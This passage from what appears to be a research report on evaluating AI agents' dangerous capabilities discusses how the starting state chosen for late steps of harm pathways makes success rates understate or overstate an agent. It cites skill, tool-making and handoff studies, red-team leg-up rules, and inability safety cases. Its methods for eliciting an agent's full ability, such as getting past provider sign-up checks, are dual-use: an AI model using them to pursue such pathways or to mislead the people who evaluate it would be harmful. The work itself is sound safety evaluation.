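But these curves don't show how much of the rise comes from accumulated knowledge and how much from extra attempts. Suppose an agent learns nothing from its failures, and each try at a difficult step uses 5 million tokens and succeeds 10% of the time. With 10 million tokens it gets two tries and has a 19% chance of passing. With 100 million it gets twenty tries and has an 88% chance. The curve rises steeply even though the agent is no better at the step on its twentieth try than on its first. Some of the rise also comes from task length, since completing 32 steps takes more tokens than completing five.

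If extra attempts cause the improvement, a fresh agent placed at a supplied start with the same remaining budget should do about as well at a late step as one that worked its way there. If accumulated knowledge causes it, the fresh agent will do worse unless the evaluator supplies that knowledge.

A comparison by McFadyen and colleagues on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity comes closer to answering this question. They tested whether one long run was more likely to succeed than ten separate runs with a tenth of the budget each. On average across models, the ten short runs did better on every benchmark, although the advantage was small on the three that involved a persistent environment. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the success rates were 72% for the ten short runs combined and 66% for the long run.

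Some of the newest models did better with one long run. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did worse on TerminalBench when its budget was split across ten shorter runs. It may have benefited in the single run from what it had learned earlier, but a tenth of the budget may also have been too little to finish some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues didn't make this comparison on The Last Ones, so it remains unknown how much accumulated knowledge contributed to the rising curves there.

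## Do aids that agents make for themselves work better than supplied ones?

An evaluator who can't save an agent's own scripts and notes might put aids written by someone else into the starting state. Whether that makes up for the loss depends on how well supplied aids work compared with self-made ones. Researchers have compared the two on programming, office work and data analysis, but not on harm pathways.

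### Skills written by experts and by agents

Many agents can now use skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material, and the agent can open it when it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination attempted each task three times without skills and three times with curated ones, which people had selected and checked for quality.

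The curated skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gains were largest on tasks that required a specialised procedure. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. The skill included the name of the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls for it, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. An agent wouldn't learn such a method by exploring a machine.

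An ordinary supplied aid would probably help less than these skills did. Li, Chen and colleagues chose their skills from the top quarter for quality, and their reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without such guidance. Even so, the skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of these skills described a method that was correct but more elaborate than the task needed, or relied on software that the agent couldn't debug. Long instructions also seemed to help less. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 points for tasks with short or medium-length instructions.

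The gain from the skills also depended on the software around the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Gemini CLI, Google's own agent software, and 19.0 points in OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

Li, Chen and colleagues then tested whether agents could write useful skills for themselves. An agent read a task's instructions, looked around its environment, and wrote skills for that type of task. It had instructions not to solve the task itself. A new session of the same agent then attempted the task with those skills but without the first session's reasoning. Three combinations went through this procedure:

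| Software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills, while the curated ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Claude Code ran at its maximum effort setting with the self-written skills but at a lower setting without skills. More effort usually helps, so this probably doesn't explain why it scored lower with the self-written skills. A few trials with self-written skills are also missing, but even if all of them had passed, the pass rates would rise by only 1 to 3 points.

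An earlier edition of *SkillsBench* reported a much smaller loss. Five combinations, mostly with older models, wrote down relevant procedures before solving the tasks, and their pass rates fell by 1.3 points on average. Only Claude Opus 4.6 improved, by 1.4 points. The two editions differ in their models, tasks and test procedure, so the larger loss in the later one doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

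### Why the self-written skills did badly

Li, Chen and colleagues looked for the reasons in a small number of runs, most of which they chose because the results were extreme. The most common problem was that the agent never opened its skills, which happened in 10 of the 12 runs they audited from Codex and Gemini CLI. An unopened skill can explain why scores didn't rise, but not why they fell by 11 points. The agents in these two combinations also wrote their skills in separate sessions, so the writing didn't take time away from the task. Most of the drop therefore remains unexplained.

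In Claude Code, the agent had to write its skill and solve the task in the same run, and writing the skill sometimes displaced solving the task. One task was to convert a 3D model to another file format. While writing its skill, the agent produced a correct conversion and checked it, but saved it only to a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent submitted anything, so it failed the task.

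Other skills contained mistakes stated as fact. For a task to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both sessions that used this skill, the agent ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. This example is weaker than it looks because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring to accept the millimetre reading as well.

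The most informative result for tests of harm pathways is also the audit's clearest success for a self-written skill. Claude Code had to fix a web app with an unstable layout, and it passed every trial with its own skill and none with the curated one. It had written its skill in the environment where it would later do the task, so it could name the exact components at fault and the order in which to fix them. The curated skill gave only general guidance and some measuring tools.

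Li, Chen and colleagues reasonably call this leakage, because they wanted skills that apply to a whole class of tasks. But an agent on a harm pathway doesn't need its aids to be general. It learns about a particular network or server during the early steps, and the late steps often take place on the same system. An own-state start should preserve this knowledge, even though it counts as contamination in a benchmark of reusable skills.

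The timing also differs, because the agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before attempting the task, whereas an agent on a pathway makes its aids during the earlier steps and can test them there. In the web-service example, the monitoring script was already running against the right server when the late step began, so the agent would probably have noticed a serious mistake in it by then. *SkillsBench* therefore provides good evidence that agents are poor at writing instructions in advance, but little evidence about aids that have already worked.

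### Skills extracted from past runs

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that models wrote from earlier attempts at five kinds of task: chores in a simulated home, spreadsheets, programming, web search and calling software tools. A model first attempted half of the tasks of one kind. The same model or another one then read the records of the successes and failures, listed what had worked and what had gone wrong, and condensed the lists into a single skill. The original model then attempted the other half of the tasks with this skill in its instructions.

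Six models did the tasks and five wrote the skills, which gave 150 combinations across the five areas. The skill improved performance in 75% of them and reduced it in the rest. Skills were least reliable in the simulated home, where they reduced performance in 47% of combinations, compared with 13% each for spreadsheets and programming. Most effects were small, and the average across all 150 combinations was a gain of about 2.3 percentage points.

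These results look better than those for the self-written skills in *SkillsBench*, as we would expect if writing from experience helps. But the two studies also differ in their models, their tasks, and how the skill reached the agent. Huang and colleagues put the skill in the instructions, so the agent couldn't miss it. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

Their table allows a cleaner comparison between aids an agent wrote and aids another model wrote for it. Five of the models both wrote skills and used them. On average, they gained 2.4 points from a skill they wrote themselves and 2.6 points from a skill another model wrote from the same runs. Averages over such different tasks are crude, but there is no sign that a model benefits more from its own writing. Sometimes another model's skill helped far more. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points on spreadsheets from its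 own skill and 14.7 from one by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that was worse at spreadsheets.

In the handoff experiment by KC and Budathoki, Qwen wrote summary notes on its own unfinished work. Compared with the files alone, adding these notes raised a new Qwen agent's success rate by 5.0 percentage points, Devstral's by 9.4 and Gemma's by 1.7. Only Devstral's gain was statistically significant. These results also suggest that authorship does not matter a great deal, because if it did, Qwen should have benefited the most.

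How well an aid works therefore seems to depend on the experience behind it, not on who put that experience into words. Evaluators could then, in principle, supply a good substitute. But in both studies the writer worked from a record of the agent's own attempts, and an evaluator who builds a supplied start without running the agent through the early steps has no such record.

### Tools written during a run

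Agents have also built up aids while working. Voyager, a 2023 agent that explored the game Minecraft, saved the programs it wrote in a library so it could reuse them. More recent evidence comes from coding agents.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, started from a simple agent that could only run commands in a terminal. They changed its instructions so that it could write its own tools, as scripts, at any time. They also added a short message after every step prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help. They did not change the underlying software.

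On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, all four models solved more problems with the new instructions:

| Model | Terminal only | Terminal and self-made tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The gains of 3 to 5 points are modest, but the baseline was already high and the extra cost was small. For GPT-5, the average cost per problem fell slightly.

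Some of the tools improved on ordinary commands. One edited files and printed a warning if it couldn't find the text it was meant to replace. The standard command reports success in that case, which could make the agent think it had changed the file. Other tools suited only one problem. While working on a library catalogue, an agent wrote a script to display records stored in an unusual format so that it could read the test cases. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent couldn't have prepared such a tool at the outset, because the need becomes clear only during the work.

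A smaller experiment supports this argument, though not conclusively. On 50 of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without making tools, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned tools, and 76% when it also received the reminder after each step. The last two figures differ by only six problems, and the tools may not explain the difference, since the agent made about three per problem in both conditions. Stopping to reflect after every step could have helped by itself.

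Xia and colleagues also compared self-made tools with supplied ones. SWE-agent, an earlier coding agent with almost 7,000 lines of code, comes with file-viewing and editing tools that people designed. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.6% with SWE-agent and 45.8% with the tools it made for itself. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the agent's own tools seem to have been about as good as the supplied ones. That is still impressive, because the agent had to write them while solving each problem.

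Weak models didn't benefit from making their own tools. GPT-5 Nano's success rate on the 50 problems fell from 44% to 14%, because it misunderstood the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5 Mini solved one fewer problem, while GPT-5 solved four more and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved seven more. These models are about a year old, so current ones may well make better use of tool-making.

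These experiments show that capable agents make useful aids when the work calls for them, so an agent might well reach a late step with a valuable script that it would lack if it began from a supplied start. But they also show that such an agent can start with a bare terminal and write what it needs within the same task. If it can replace the missing script in a few minutes, the supplied start delays it only by those minutes.

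### Continuing another model's work

A supplied start can also contain someone else's work. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured how this affects a model by switching models partway through SWE-bench Verified problems. They paired a cheaper, weaker model with a stronger one from the same company, and switched at one of seven points in roughly the first half of a typical run. The second model always received the edited files, and in some conditions it also received the full transcript or a summary.

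| Model that continued the work | Working alone from the start | With the other model's files and transcript | With the other model's files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, after the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Haiku 4.5, after Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

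Taking over another model's work, with the full transcript, hurt the stronger models and helped the weaker ones. Opus did 10 points worse when it took over from Haiku than when it did all the work itself. Haiku did 11 points better when it took over from Opus. The effects for the GPT models were larger, at 16 and 17 points.

The transcript made each effect stronger. A stronger model did better without the weaker model's transcript, while a weaker model did better with the stronger model's. *AgentBaton* (2026) reports a related pattern with other models. Capable models usually did at least as well with a weaker model's history in a log file as with it in their context. For two of the three histories from capable models, the weaker model mostly did better with the history in its context than in a log file.

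Starting from a golden solution is probably like taking over from a stronger model. That would explain why GPT-3.5-turbo did much better in the agent script task by Højmark and colleagues when it started from a human's solution than from its own. It also suggests that the same golden solution helps a strong agent less, because the agent's own work would have been nearly as good.

The harm to stronger models may not occur in every pathway. Ganz and colleagues also tested full transcripts on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that require web searches. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from Luna, it recovered 96% of the difference between the two models. A search leaves behind mostly facts, which another model can use or ignore, whereas a bad edit stays in the code until someone finds it. For an attacker, taking over a list of machines and software versions is more like taking over a search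 than a coding task.

Failed work is even harder for another agent to take over. In August 2025 the agent company Letta took runs in which GPT-4o-mini had failed tasks in Terminal-Bench and had five other models continue from where they ended. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports that those models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% from the failed states. Part of the drop may come from selection, because the second group included only tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed, which are probably harder. Scores fell when the models were given a summary of the failed attempt, and fell further when they were given the full history. All of these models are old by now, but the SWE-Residual experiment found large drops when much newer models started from unfinished work.

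An agent may also fail to repair a bad state because nothing prompts it to try. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) finds that agents operating a computer through its screen rarely try to undo earlier damage during an ordinary run. It describes their ability to recover as "latent rather than absent", since they recover more when explicitly instructed to. But even the best models couldn't recover completely.

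These studies suggest that model rankings may change with the starting point. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of Letta's five models from a fresh start but came third from the failed states, while GPT-5 rose to first place despite scoring only 20.2% from a fresh start. The models' order on DeepSWE also reversed in SWE-Residual. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* compares six models on 1,039 tasks, and the models best at finding relevant evidence in a code repository were not the best at continuing work already under way. With five or six models in each study, a few changes of place could be due to chance. But an evaluator who has tested models only from fresh starts shouldn't assume that the model that looked safest would still look safest after doing its own early steps.

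### When a plain start understates an agent and when it flatters it

A plain supplied start gives the agent the access and resources that a late step requires, but no scripts, notes or history. It removes the agent's aids and also whatever mess the agent would have made. A rough formula shows how the two effects combine. Let *a* be the chance that the agent would arrive with a useful aid after doing the early steps itself, and *b* the chance that it makes an equivalent aid in time after a plain start. Let *g* be the number of percentage points the aid adds to its success rate, and *m* the number it would lose to clutter and mistakes from its own early work. If these effects simply add up, then:

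amount by which a plain start understates the agent = (*a* − *b*) × *g* − *m*

A negative result means the start overstates the agent's performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong agent would arrive with a useful aid 80% of the time and could make one from a plain start 50% of the time. The aid adds 30 points, and the agent's own mess takes away 4. The plain start understates this agent's performance by 0.3 × 30 − 4 = 5 points. A weaker agent might arrive with the aid 20% of the time, make one from a plain start 10% of the time, and lose 15 points to its own mess. The result is 0.1 × 30 − 15 = −12, so the plain start overstates this agent's performance by 12 points.

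Live-SWE-agent suggests that *b* is often high for simple tools, because good models can write them quickly when needed. *b* is close to zero for aids that depend on time the agent never had. An agent in a fresh account can rewrite the monitoring script in a minute, but it can't produce a log of last week's reboots.

The value of an aid, *g*, seems to be a few points for general coding tools and far more when the step depends on a fact or method the agent would otherwise lack. The curated skills in *SkillsBench* and the agent's own list of faulty components in the web app are both examples of the second case.

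The setback from the agent's own mess, *m*, is the hardest to judge. The most damaging inherited states came from weaker models or failed attempts. An agent that has completed the early steps should have left fewer problems behind, though it may still have written a wrong note or misconfigured a machine.

A plain start is therefore most likely to understate a capable agent's ability on a step that depends on details of the particular system, especially when the agent has little time to relearn them or can't risk an early failure. It is most likely to overstate the ability of a weak or careless agent whose own early work would have hindered it, and of any agent whose early steps would have used up much of its budget. Adding an expert's finished work to the start overstates weak agents' ability further.

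Better models probably move from the second group towards the first. They make better tools and should leave fewer mistakes behind, so both parts of the formula change in the same direction. They can also replace a missing tool more easily, which has the opposite effect, but that doesn't help with knowledge that takes time to collect. A plain start that overstated what 2024 models could do could therefore understate what a current model can do.

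## How can an evaluation avoid underestimating an agent that makes its own aids?

Evaluators can change a late-step test in six ways to give an agent back some of what it would have gained from doing the early steps itself. They can save the agent's own state, help it only where it gets stuck, give it time to prepare, increase its budget, compare several starting points, or check the results against full runs. These methods correct different errors and require different amounts of resources, and evaluators can combine them.

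### Saving the agent's own state

An own-state start is the most faithful of the six. The evaluator runs the agent from the beginning and, whenever the agent passes the early step, saves its files, running programs, context, memory and remaining budget. Each late-step run then begins from a copy of a randomly chosen saved state.

Researchers outside dangerous-capability testing already do this. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes software for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The software saves a checkpoint of the workspace, the state of the programs and the agent's context, and later attempts restore it in an isolated copy. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) rebuilt states in a text-based simulation of household chores by replaying the agent's recorded actions. They checked that the agent's view, available actions and prompt matched the original. Replaying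 is riskier on a live network, where a server may respond differently the second time, so a full snapshot is probably safer there.

Starting from a snapshot of the agent's own state keeps its clutter and mistakes as well as its aids, so it doesn't make the agent look better than it is. The remaining errors come from what the snapshot misses. For example, a login session may expire before the evaluator restores the snapshot, or the agent may have left a program running on a machine the snapshot doesn't cover.

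The main cost is the early runs. If the agent passes the early step half the time, collecting 50 saved states takes about 100 runs, but at a 5% pass rate it takes about 1,000. An evaluator can save money by using each state several times, although repeated runs from one state provide less information than runs from separate states. In the web-service example, where only 40% of the states contain a useful script, five runs from each of ten states provide about as much information as 23 runs from separate states.

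If the evaluator saves each state in full and continues it only once, the test is the same as a set of full runs with a pause in the middle. Saving states is therefore useful only when the evaluator reuses them or compares them with other starting points.

### Helping the agent only where it gets stuck

The agent can also start at the first step and receive help only if it fails to get past a step. It then continues in its own workspace, with its own files and context. Financial-sector tests give this kind of help, called a leg-up, and the testers keep the tools and footholds they already have. The European Commission allows a leg-up only when testers can't advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative, which includes running out of time.

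This approach keeps everything the agent made before it got stuck, but it can't supply what the agent would have made or learned by solving the difficult step itself. The context will also contain a series of failed attempts, which may distract the agent or help it avoid what doesn't work. Each run has to go through the early steps, so it takes longer than a run from a supplied start, and someone has to decide when to help.

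The evaluator should set the condition for giving help in advance and find out why the agent is stuck. Norges Bank, for example, lets an insider open a malicious file for testers who can't get an employee to open it, but only if the earlier attempts failed because employees didn't cooperate. If a technical control blocked the file, the firm's defences worked and the condition isn't met.

Older guidelines from ARC Evals, the organisation now called METR, make a similar distinction for AI agents. If an agent fails because of a software bug or a refusal that a little training would remove, the evaluator may fix the problem and let the run continue from that point. The evaluator should not correct failures that reflect the model's own limits. ARC Evals described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

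An evaluator who gives an agent a leg-up past a real failure therefore needs to record separately that the agent failed the early step and whether it passed the late step with help. Counting the whole run as a success would overstate what the agent can do alone, and discarding the run would lose the evidence about the late step.

Phuong's team tried to combine help and performance into a single number. When an agent made no progress on a milestone, it produced several candidates for each next action, ranked by how likely the model was to write them, and an expert chose the first useful one. Choosing candidate number *i* counted as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, or one bit for the top candidate and about 3.6 bits for the third. The team then converted the total into a probability of success.

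Højmark and colleagues objected that the method counts at least one bit for even a trivial step. If an agent's top candidate is right ten times in a row, the method estimates its chance of success at 1 in 1,024. It therefore severely underestimates an agent that needed no help. A plain record of what the evaluator supplied, and when, is more useful than this conversion to a probability.

### What to record about each piece of help

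Financial-sector testers keep records of this kind. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the plan for each leg-up to state who will grant it, by when and through what procedure. The firm's control team, which manages the test, and the supervising authority's test manager must both agree before the testers receive one. For each leg-up, Norges Bank adds a code, what the leg-up makes up for, and the condition for using it.

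The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires testers to report, after the test, the leg-ups they received and the attack paths that failed. The table below adapts these rules to the web-service example.

| What to record | In a financial-sector test | In the web-service test (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| The help itself | LU-A-01: network addresses of the target systems | H-01: login for a working account |
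| What it makes up for | The time a real attacker would have to search the network | The agent's failure to pass the provider's sign-up checks |
| When the testers or agent may have it | After one or more attempts show that the search takes too long | After the provider rejects two applications |
| Who provides it | A named party, by a deadline in the test plan | A program, as soon as the condition is met |
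| What happened | Targets reached and missed, attack paths that worked and failed, changes to the plan | Steps passed with and without help, and tokens used before and after it |

The ECB also requires testers to list any tools that may remain on the firm's systems, with their file names and locations, so the firm can remove them. An AI evaluator could use the same kind of list to identify the aids an agent made before reaching the late step.

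### Time and tokens to prepare

If the evaluator has no saved states, the agent can start from a supplied state and get time to prepare before the late step begins. During this time, it can inspect the machine, write tools and test them. The evaluator then starts timing the late step, leaving the agent's files and context in place.

A preparation period helps most when an early failure would end the test. In the web-service example, an agent with a bare account could use a day of preparation to write the monitoring script before the first overnight crash. The length of the period matters too, because an agent that prepares for only an hour in the afternoon won't see the server's nightly reboot.

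A preparation period can lead an evaluator to overestimate the agent, because an agent that knows exactly which step comes next may prepare better than one that was busy getting the account. Preparation can also lower performance. In *SkillsBench*, agents that wrote instructions before attempting a task scored lower. An evaluator should therefore let the agent test its tools on the supplied machine, and should also run the late step without a preparation period. A reasonable length for the preparation period is the time that agents spend on the early step in full runs, if such runs exist.

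The token budget can also lead an evaluation to underestimate the agent. Suppose an agent has 2 million tokens for the whole pathway and usually uses 600,000 on the early step. An agent continuing its own work would have 1.4 million left and would already know the server. A fresh agent given 1.4 million would have to use some of them to learn about the server. Giving it the full 2 million lets it use the extra 600,000 to rebuild tools and knowledge.

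The larger budget removes only the underestimate that a tight limit causes. It may be too generous, because an agent that needs no preparation can use the extra tokens for more attempts at the late step. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing with equal budgets for each stage and also with a total that matches the full run. The second comparison often takes little extra testing. An evaluator can give the agent 2 million tokens and record whether it had already succeeded by 1.4 million, although an agent that can see its limit may plan differently when the limit is higher.

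### Comparing several starts

An evaluator who doesn't know which aids the agent would have brought to a step can test that step from several starting points, ranging from bare access to expert-made tools. The model, the task and the scoring rule should stay the same. OpenAI did something similar when it added a plan and then partial solver code to its cyber scenarios, though it also changed the scoring rule.

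Other benchmarks show how to build the expert end of the range. *SUPER* (2024) tests whether agents can set up and run code from research projects. Experts first wrote complete solutions, then the researchers removed part of each one and gave the agent the code that came before the gap.

Comparing starts exposes an error that a single start would hide, but the true rate may still lie outside the measured range. For example, all the starts might lack the same piece of knowledge. The supplied parts also have to fit together. Peng, Lyu and colleagues point out that a correct solution to one stage may not work with the starting state that an evaluator prepared for the next. An expert's monitoring script is useless if it depends on software that the agent's hosting company doesn't allow. Adding starts also adds runs, so three starts with 50 runs each take 150 runs.

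### Checking against full runs

Full runs show whether the other five measures have worked. Peng, Lyu and colleagues suggest computing the full-path prediction from the separate stages first, then running the whole task and comparing the two. They call the difference the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln(predicted success rate ÷ observed success rate)

A negative residual means the agent did better in full runs than the separate tests predicted. In the web-service example, the bare account predicts 5% and the true rate is 15%, so the residual is ln(5/15) = −1.1. Starting with the expert's script gives a prediction of 30% and a residual of +0.7.

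These figures would be quite uncertain. With 100 trials of the first step, 50 trials of the second step from a bare account, and 100 full runs, the data in this example would be compatible with anything from a slight underestimate to an eightfold one. At AISI's price of roughly $85 for a long range run, the 100 full runs would cost about $8,500.

When an agent almost never finishes the pathway, the evaluator can do the full runs on an easier version. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes software that builds such versions automatically by joining single vulnerabilities into longer attacks. The software produced 1,148 working ranges from 287 attack chains, varying the number of steps, the size of the network and the information given to the agent. An evaluator could choose ranges short enough for the agent to finish fairly often and measure the error of the stage-by-stage estimate on those ranges.

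An easy pathway gives the agent less need and less opportunity to build useful tools, so the underestimate measured there will probably be smaller than on the harder version. Testing pathways of several lengths would help, because an error that grows with each added step is likely to be larger still on the full pathway.

### Which measures already have a track record?

Most of these measures already exist in some form, but often in another field or for another purpose.

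| Measure | Published use | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Own-state starts | Højmark and colleagues on short tasks; Liu and Qian on household chores | Saving a whole machine and the agent's memory in a harm-pathway test |
| Help where the agent is stuck | Leg-ups in financial-sector tests; expert choices by Phuong's team | Giving an agent one recorded leg-up, after which it continues alone |
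| Preparation period | *SkillsBench* comes closest, with agents that wrote skills before a task | Letting the agent build and test tools before a late step |
| Larger token budget | A recommendation by Peng, Lyu and colleagues to match the full run's total budget | Testing a fresh agent with and without the early steps' share |
| Several starts | OpenAI's three configurations | Adding an own-state start and reporting the full range |
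| Full runs as a check | Højmark and colleagues on ten short tasks | Using easier versions to estimate the error on a harder one |

The preparation period has the weakest support, because the closest experiment found that preparing in advance lowered scores. The best-supported method is to start the agent from a state it produced itself. Højmark and colleagues found that estimates made this way agreed with strictly graded full runs on nine of ten tasks.

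### When the agent never passes the early step

An agent that never passes the early step leaves no successful state to save, and a larger budget may not change that. In Liu and Qian's experiment, the weaker of two versions of a model got within two actions of finishing in only 13% of its runs, even with up to 48 actions per run. The stronger version got there more often with only eight. The weaker version usually failed because it kept repeating actions that had no effect.

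The best option is usually to help the agent at the point where it is stuck, because the agent then keeps whatever it has already made. The evaluator can also make the early step easier and save the agent's state afterwards. In the web-service example, the provider could drop its sign-up checks but still take a day to create the account, so the agent would have as much time as before to write its monitoring script. Both options leave the late step unchanged, but the agent may reach it with fewer tools than an agent that had solved the original problem.

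A third option is to have a stronger model complete the early step, then give its files, and perhaps its transcript, to the agent under test. These come from a real run, so they may be more realistic than an expert's tidy solution. They also seem to help weaker models. Liu and Qian's weaker version finished the task from 44% of the states it had reached itself and 59% of the states the stronger version had reached, even though all the states were exactly two actions from success.

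The first figure comes from only 16 states, so chance could explain the difference. In a second set of simulated rooms, the rates were 32% and 53%, but the weaker version had again reached few states itself. The stronger version finished from almost all of the states in the first set, whichever version had reached them. Ganz and colleagues found that weaker models had a similar advantage when they took over programming work from stronger ones.

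This success rate measures the tested agent and the stronger model together, so the evaluator should report it under both names. It can't replace an own-state rate in the product formula.

But if the agent can't pass the early step, it will never reach the late step alone. If it fails the early step in all of 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that its success rate there is below 3%. If that step is unavoidable, the same limit applies to its success rate on the full pathway. The late-step result matters mainly if someone or something else does the early step, such as a criminal or a stronger model, or if a later version of the agent learns to do it. In the first case, the agent would start from artifacts it didn't make, so testing it with another system's artifacts is realistic.

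### A complete design for the web-service example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent can keep the web service running for a week. The evaluator first runs the sign-up step 100 times, and the agent gets an account in 50 of those runs. (All the results in this example are invented.) The evaluator saves all 50 states and then tests the second step from three starts, with 50 runs each:

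- **Bare account:** a working login and an empty directory.
- **Own state:** each of the 50 saved states, used once.
- **Expert's tools:** a working login, a tested monitoring script, a log of the past week's reboots and a short note explaining both.

Each run uses its own copy of the server, so all 150 runs can take place in the same week. The servers reboot at the same time each night. A run passes if the service responds to at least 99% of checks, a threshold the evaluator sets in advance. Agents in the own-state condition continue with their remaining tokens, while the others receive the budget for the whole pathway.

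For each run, the evaluator logs:

- the model version, agent software and starting state
- every command and its output, with the time and the tokens used so far
- every script or note the agent creates, and when it first uses it
- whether the agent opened, ran or changed each supplied file
- any refusal, outside help or technical fault
- the reason for failure, as judged from the transcript

Listing a directory shouldn't count as opening its files. Running a script is also different from reading it, because an agent can start a program without knowing what it does. The instructions should say that the supplied files exist. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the agent happens to find them.

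The results might look like this:

| Start | Runs passed, out of 50 | Late-step rate (95% interval) | Full-path estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare account | 5 | 10% (3% to 22%) | 5% |
| Own state | 15 | 30% (18% to 45%) | 15% |
| Expert's tools | 30 | 60% (45% to 74%) | 30% |

The full-path estimate multiplies each late-step rate by the 50% success rate at sign-up. The evaluator should report all three rows, describe the range as 5% to 30%, and give 15% as the best estimate because it comes from the agent's own states. The evaluator shouldn't average the rows, because the result would depend on which starts happened to be included. The range shows how much the choice of start matters. It isn't a confidence interval, and each row has its own sampling error.

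Suppose the agent opened the expert's script in only 35 of the 50 runs. The 60% rate then describes an agent that has access to the script, and the rate for an agent that uses it could be higher. The evaluator should report how many runs used the script and, if the result matters for an inability argument, run another 50 trials with the script and the note in the prompt.

If the true rates are 10% from the bare account and 30% from the agent's own states, an experiment with fifty runs per start will find a statistically significant difference only about two times in three.

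### What zero successes in 50 runs rule out

Now suppose that all 50 runs from the bare account fail. If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% one-sided confidence that the success rate is below about 6%. That may still be high for a serious harm. An agent with a 5.8% success rate would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 45% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

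This limit applies only to the bare account and does not cap the success rate of an agent that arrives with a monitoring script. In the example, such an agent succeeds 60% of the time.

If all three starts produced zero successes, combining them into 150 failures would give an upper limit of 2% on the average of the three success rates, not on each rate. The agent could have no chance of success from two of the starts and a 5.8% chance from the third, and there would still be a 5% probability of seeing no successes.

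The runs also have to be independent. Fifty failures support the 5.8% limit for the mix of states the agent reaches if each run starts from a different saved state. If the failures come from ten states, with five runs each, the evidence is weaker because those ten states might all happen to lack a script.

### Do generous starts exaggerate the danger?

Developers may object that expert-made tools make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Peng, Lyu and colleagues provide good evidence for this in programming. In their ChainSWE experiment, agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In the second condition, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when they started from correct code.

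A supplied start can also reveal part of the answer. A script that restarts the service after a reboot shows the agent that the server reboots, and telling the agent which step comes next may save it some planning. Norges Bank's rule against handing over the final target is a sensible limit, since an expert's tools can make the late step easier but shouldn't complete it.

Within that limit, the high estimate is deliberate, because an inability argument has to hold even if the agent starts well prepared. An agent that fails from a bare account might only have lacked a script, so the case for inability is much stronger if it also fails after opening and correctly using an expert's script. Even then, the expert's start isn't guaranteed to give an upper limit, because supplied material can mislead an agent, as the password examples did in Cruiser.

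The exaggeration becomes a problem when a developer or evaluator publishes only the generous result. In the web-service example, a 60% success rate with expert tools could lead a developer to add costly safeguards against an agent that succeeds 30% of the time from its own states. The 10% rate from the bare account could lead the developer to add too few. The evaluator should report both results and state what each start contained. If the results differ widely, the next experiment should test whether the agent can make the expert's tools itself.

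## What can late-step results show about danger?

A late-step success rate describes one step under test conditions, but decisions about safeguards concern harm in the world. Developers can connect the two with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote such a template for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They based it on inability, which they consider the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a system won't do something. The standard is demanding because a system counts as unable only if it couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

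### The premises of an inability argument

With a failed late-step test as the evidence, the argument goes like this:

- Necessity: the harm requires this step.
- Difficulty: the test is no harder than the real step.
- Elicitation: the evaluator brought out the best performance the agent can give.
- Failure: the agent failed the test.
- Conclusion: the agent probably can't cause the harm by this path.

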